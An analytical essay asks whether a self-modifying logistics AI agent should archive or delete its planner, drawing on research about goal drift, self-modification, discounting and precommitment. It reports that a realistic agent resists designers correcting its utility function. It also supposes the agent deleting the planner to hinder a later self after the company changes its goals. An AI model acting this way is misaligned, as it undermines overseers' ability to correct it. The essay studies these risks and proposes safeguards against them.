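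Some agents do revise their goals when they can. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment in which self-improving coding agents could also edit a written statement of their values in every round. On a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task. The range of average scores among agents that started with different values was also a third as wide as it was with fixed values. If the logistics agent's goals narrowed to fit ordinary deliveries in the same way, it might come to care less about the rare problems for which it kept the planner.

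### Goals as inputs and goals in the weights

A* takes its destination as an input. If the agent now needs to minimize fuel use instead of time, a programmer can replace the travel times on the map with fuel use, adjust the heuristic to match, and run the same search.

A neural planner may need more help with a new goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes planners that use a frozen world model and score each predicted outcome by its distance from a target. Such a planner can get stuck even if its predictions are perfect, just as a driver might never reach an address across a river if he refused to drive away from it to get to the bridge. When given a nearer target from recorded experience, the same planners reached goals they had otherwise missed. The logistics agent should therefore store some records of past plans, so that a later agent can break a new goal into targets the old planner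 can reach.

The planner's world model also has to represent whatever the new goal is about. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes an agent that learns a model of its environment and then computes utility as a separate function of that model. The designer describes what the agent should care about, such as a person's health or a business's debts, and the agent looks for matching structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A stored planner has the same problem if its world model doesn't represent fuel, however carefully the agent describes the new goal.

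Other networks plan but have no input for specifying a different goal. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined a network that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error. The network represents whole sequences of future moves, and these affect what it does next, but it uses them only to solve the puzzle. The paper also notes a risk that a network learns a different goal from the one its designers intended, so an agent that knows how a network was trained still can't be certain of the network's built-in goal.

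A built-in goal can still be adjusted. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. It pursued several goals, depending on the context, and 11 of its internal channels tracked the cheese's location. The researchers could steer it towards a different place by changing a single number in the running network. They describe its goals as redundant and distributed, so there was no single component to swap. Moving a target in a maze is also much easier than replacing speed with fuel economy as the goal throughout a trillion-parameter planner.

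### Four cases

| Planner | The agent's goals are the same | The agent's goals have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its goal as an input | It plans for the goal that both the earlier and later agents have | It plans for the new goal, which the earlier agent may oppose |
| Has a goal in its weights | It plans for the agent's goal without instructions, if training gave it the right one | It plans for the old goal, so the later agent may refuse to use it or may alter it |

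If the agent's goals haven't changed, either kind of planner can help, though an agent with a built-in planner should check what the planner does in unusual situations. Mini and colleagues' network pursued different goals in different contexts. Similarly, a planner that aims for speed on ordinary days might aim for something else during a flood.

If the agent's goals have changed, a planner that accepts any goal will serve the new ones just as well as the old. That helps the later agent, but storing the planner can be worse than deleting it by the earlier agent's standards. The dominance argument for free storage doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that the agent would keep its goals.

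Let *B* be the value of storing the planner if the agent's goals stay the same, *q* the chance that they change to ones the earlier agent opposes, and *H* the harm the later agent would then do with the planner. Storage is worth:

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *H*

With the earlier figure of $193,000 for *B* and a 10% chance of opposed goals, deletion is better only if the harm exceeds about $1.7 million. Most changes in goals would do much less harm than that. For example, an agent trying to save fuel and one trying to save time would both try to keep their vans away from a closed port.

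Deletion also protects the earlier agent's goals only if the later agent can't easily get another planner, so it prevents little if the company can rent an equally good one. If a replacement would be very expensive, deletion could hold back a later agent with bad goals, but the company would face the same expense to replace the planner if the agent's goals hadn't changed.

If the planner has a built-in goal, it will still plan for that goal after the agent's goal has changed. A planner trained to find fast routes might recommend ones that burn a lot of fuel to an agent that now needs to save it, and the agent may not notice because the plans would still be competent. Before storing the planner, the agent should record what the planner was trained to achieve. A later agent should also test it on problems where the old and new goals conflict.

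The agent can then get some use out of the planner without changing it, for example by generating fifty plans and choosing the one that uses the least fuel. This works only if the fifty include a fuel-efficient plan, and a planner that discards slow routes early may never produce one. Fine-tuning a copy could change the planner's goal, but it could also weaken the copy's other skills, as fine-tuning often does.

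Restoring an old component may not bring back the agent's old goals. In small tests, *Layered Mutability* (2026) reversed an edit that a language-model agent had made to itself but left the agent's memories in place. After the reversal, the agent's answers were still 97% to 112% as far from its original answers as they had been before it, depending on the model and the measure. The paper also found that the memories had added little to this distance, which weakens the evidence. If memories do carry goals, the agent would have to archive or remove those memories as well.

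### When an agent protects its goals

An agent might also avoid the problem by refusing to change its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out when an agent would do this. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use from then on. They compare three ways the agent could value the future.

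| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | The current one |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one, even if it is about to change it |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will actually have |

They illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It could set its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent does this because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. A realistic agent refuses because its later self would have no reason to play well, and losing is bad by its current standards. An ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep playing the same way however it changes its code, so it could damage itself by accident.

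These agents would probably treat an archived planner differently too. If storage were free, an ignorant agent would be indifferent between keeping and deleting the planner, because it would overlook the effect on its later decisions. At $23 a month, it would delete the planner. A hedonistic agent might adopt a goal that its heuristics always satisfy, and then port strikes would no longer matter to it. A realistic agent would predict that its heuristics will fail in a strike and keep the planner if the expected benefit is large enough.

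Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts chooses actions that are just as good by its original utility function. If a new policy would make a worse choice after some observation, the agent would foresee that loss and count it when deciding whether to adopt the policy, so adopting it would not be optimal. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents.

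Under this result, an agent may still rewrite itself to save computing time if its behaviour stays essentially the same, and moving an idle planner to disk could be such a change. The result also applies only to situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy could perform terribly in a situation that the agent's own choices rule out.

A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a badly chosen one. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent will resist if its designers want to correct a mistake in that function. Suppose the logistics agent learns that the company will change its goal from speed to fuel economy next month. If it can't prevent the change, it might delete the archived planner so that its later self will be less effective at a goal it currently opposes. To guard against this, the company should keep its own copy of the planner where the agent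 can't delete it.

### How small errors can grow

No real agent finds the best action every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends the model to agents whose choices are slightly worse than optimal. An agent is an *ε*-optimizer if the expected value of its choice is at most *ε* below that of the best one. The agent gains between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts utility by a factor of *γ* for each step of delay. Its total expected discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − *γ*), or 100 units if *γ* is 0.99.

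Suppose a modification will reduce the utility still available at step *t* by *δ*. From the first step, that loss looks like only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ*. An *ε*-optimizer may make the modification as long as this is no more than *ε*, so the worst expected loss at step *t* is:

min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

With *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.01, the limit grows as follows.

| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
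|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.027 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 918 | 100, or everything |

An agent could, for example, choose well for 917 steps and then switch permanently to an action that earns nothing. It would lose 100 units as valued at the time of the switch, but only 100 × 0.99^917, or slightly less than 0.01, as valued at the start. An agent that can't modify itself may also make errors of up to 0.01, but its errors don't grow in this way.

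An agent can also tolerate a large loss if it is unlikely enough. In an example adapted from the paper, a certain observation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at the first step. If a modification makes the agent useless after that observation, the agent could lose 99 units, but the expected loss is only 0.0099, which is within its tolerance.

Tětek and colleagues do not discuss stored planners, so applying their result to one is an inference. Suppose the logistics agent discounts the future by 1% a week and will next need its planner in 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If not having the planner then would lose the company $1 million, the agent would count that loss as about $43 today. An agent that tolerates errors of up to $50 could therefore delete the planner even if storage were free. The company, which may not discount the future so heavily, would still lose $1 million. With the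 same tolerance, the agent could also change its goals in ways whose worst effects come much later.

How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the company really cares so little about what happens in 19 years, the agent has made only a $43 mistake. But designers may add discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and Tětek and colleagues consider the deterioration serious in that case.

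By contrast, when the errors in an agent's knowledge stay constant, the limit on how much it can lose doesn't grow over time, though the loss can still be large. If the agent always chooses the best action by its own standards but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it can lose at most 2 of the 100 units. If instead its probabilities for what happens next are off by up to 0.01, the limit is 99.5 units, and the actual worst case is at least half of that.

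These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. They also point out that knowing it makes errors wouldn't necessarily help an agent, because the same errors could affect its reasoning about them.

### Binding a later self

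An agent may want to delete its planner because its later self would use it. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained how earlier and later selves can disagree like this even if nothing unexpected happens. He considered a person who gives less weight to dates further in the future. As time passes, each date gets closer and its weight changes, so the person may abandon a plan that once looked best.

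Suppose the logistics agent weights money *n* months away by 1/(1 + *n*). In a year, the planner could find a way to postpone van maintenance, saving $10,000 that month but costing $15,000 in repairs a month later. Today the saving is worth $10,000/13, or $769, and the repairs $15,000/14, or $1,071, so the agent opposes the plan. When the month arrives, the saving is worth $10,000 and the repairs only $7,500, so the agent will go ahead. If the agent's heuristics couldn't find the plan on their own, the agent has a reason to delete the planner today.

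Strotz shows that the conflict disappears only if the weight has the form:

*k*^*n*

With *k* = 0.9, for example, the repairs always look 35% more expensive than the saving, whether they are a year or a month away. People who don't discount like this can either precommit, by making a future action impossible or penalizing it, or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Strotz precommitted by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The logistics agent could use the second strategy by doing the maintenance a month early.

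Strotz thought people would precommit more often if they knew their future wants and opportunities. Because they don't know these, they also pay to keep their options open. A stored planner is one such option, and deleting it to prevent a $5,000 mistake would also leave the agent without a planner during a port strike.

The agent could instead give its only copy to a custodian, such as the company's safety office, which would release it only when the port authority announces a closure. The planner would then be available for a strike but not for avoiding maintenance. This fails if the later agent can persuade the custodian to ignore the condition, or has kept another copy. It also fails if nobody thought to include the emergency in the condition, or if the agent doesn't recognise that it needs the planner and so never asks for it.

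### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives an example of entrusting a decision to someone else to guard against a change in ideals. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to regard the man asking for her consent as a later self, not as the husband she made the promise to.

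In middle age, the husband does ask. Normally a person can release someone from a promise made to them, unless something such as addiction is impairing their judgment. The husband's judgment is sound, so his wife can't refuse on that ground. Parfit argues that she may still regard herself as bound, because she made the promise to the young man, who in some sense no longer exists. This argument rests on his view that identity over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and character, which can be stronger or weaker.

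*Parfit and the Russians* objects that this reasoning undermines itself. If the young man and the middle-aged man are different selves, and one self's promise can't bind another, then the young man had no right to commit the older man's land. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only their present self. So the wife's promise may bind her, but it is unclear whether her husband was entitled to ask for it.

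The company would face the same dispute if an earlier version of its agent had left the planner with a custodian and told the custodian to ignore requests from later versions. Refusing would be right if an attacker had corrupted the agent's goals, but if the company had corrected a mistake in them, refusing would preserve the mistake. A custodian who knows only that the goals have changed can't tell which happened, so the company should state in advance who may authorise a change and give the custodian a way to check that they did.

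The custodian may change as well. The wife could lose her own socialist ideals or die before her husband asks. A custodian company could get new owners, go out of business or start charging more for retrieval. Deletion avoids these risks, but it would also prevent an agent whose goals had not changed from retrieving the planner.

### Temptation

Strotz's explanation depends on preferences that shift over time. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show that a person can want fewer options even if their preferences stay the same. Someone planning lunch prefers a vegetarian meal but knows that a hamburger on the menu will be tempting. The person may resist the hamburger and still be worse off than at a restaurant that doesn't serve it. They give the value of a menu *A* as:

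*U*(*A*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

Both maximums are over everything on the menu. Here *u* measures how good each meal is if it is the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian meal has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 6 and *v* = 3. With both on the menu, the person still chooses the vegetarian meal, because its *u* + *v* is 10 and the hamburger's is 9. But the menu is worth only 7, which is 3 less than the vegetarian meal alone, because the person has to resist the hamburger.

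A stored planner could therefore reduce an agent's utility even if the agent never uses it. A software agent has no appetite, so the model would apply only if something else had a similar effect. For example, training might have left the agent with a strong tendency to call the planner, and the agent might have to use computation to override that tendency on every delivery. Removing the tendency would usually take fewer resources than deleting the planner.

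In this model, only the most tempting option on the menu matters. A general planner adds thousands of possible plans at once, and their effects might accumulate. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their main assumption excludes cumulative temptation and temptation that varies at random. In *Temptation Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this assumption excludes plausible and important cases, and they propose different assumptions.

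Custody would remove the planner from the agent's everyday options. But if the agent could get it back with a single message, it would be tempted to send that message. A compulsory 24-hour wait would help, though it would also delay access to the planner in a real emergency. The agent could instead keep the planner for now and delete it shortly before it expects to be tempted. This would keep the planner available for longer, but it works only if the agent gets some warning and still wants to delete the planner when the time comes.

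### Promises to competitors

Commitment can also be useful in dealing with others. Suppose a rival company will share its depots only if the logistics company's agent can't plan a price war against it, and sharing them would be worth $300,000 to the logistics company. Storing the planner is worth only $193,000, so deleting it would be worthwhile if that were the only way to get the deal.

But the rival has to believe the planner is gone, and the logistics company can't easily prove it. Copies of a file are identical, so watching the company erase one doesn't show there are no others. A contract with a large penalty for using a planner against the rival might be more convincing. It would work like Strotz's penalties, but only if the rival could detect a violation.

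The companies could also leave the planner with a third party that releases it only if both agree. If this satisfied the rival, the logistics company would get the depots and keep most of the planner's value. But the rival could refuse consent during a port strike to win the logistics company's customers, or demand payment for consenting. A safer arrangement would make release depend on something neither company controls, such as an official closure notice, and have the third party run the planner only to deal with that closure. A hidden copy would undermine custody just as it would undermine deletion.

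### Theft

Deleting the planner prevents anyone from stealing it later. If a stolen copy would cause $10 million in harm, the agent in the earlier model of one emergency should delete the planner when the chance of theft is above about 0.3% a year. An agent that counted only the company's losses might accept a higher risk than it should, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

An agent can lower the risk and still keep its planner by encrypting the file and leaving the key with somebody else. A standard method can split the key among three custodians so that any two can restore it but one alone learns nothing about it. If each custodian has a 99% chance of keeping its part safe each year, and losses are independent, the chance that at least two parts survive ten years is 97%, compared with 90% for a whole key held by one custodian. Destroying the key later would also make every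 encrypted copy unreadable, including any that the agent can't reach.

This protection fails if two custodians work together to steal the planner, or if a thief takes it while it is running unencrypted during a test or an emergency. The agent also has to reach two custodians before it can use the planner, which could be difficult in a flood. If a stolen planner could cause a catastrophe, even a small remaining chance of theft could justify deleting it.
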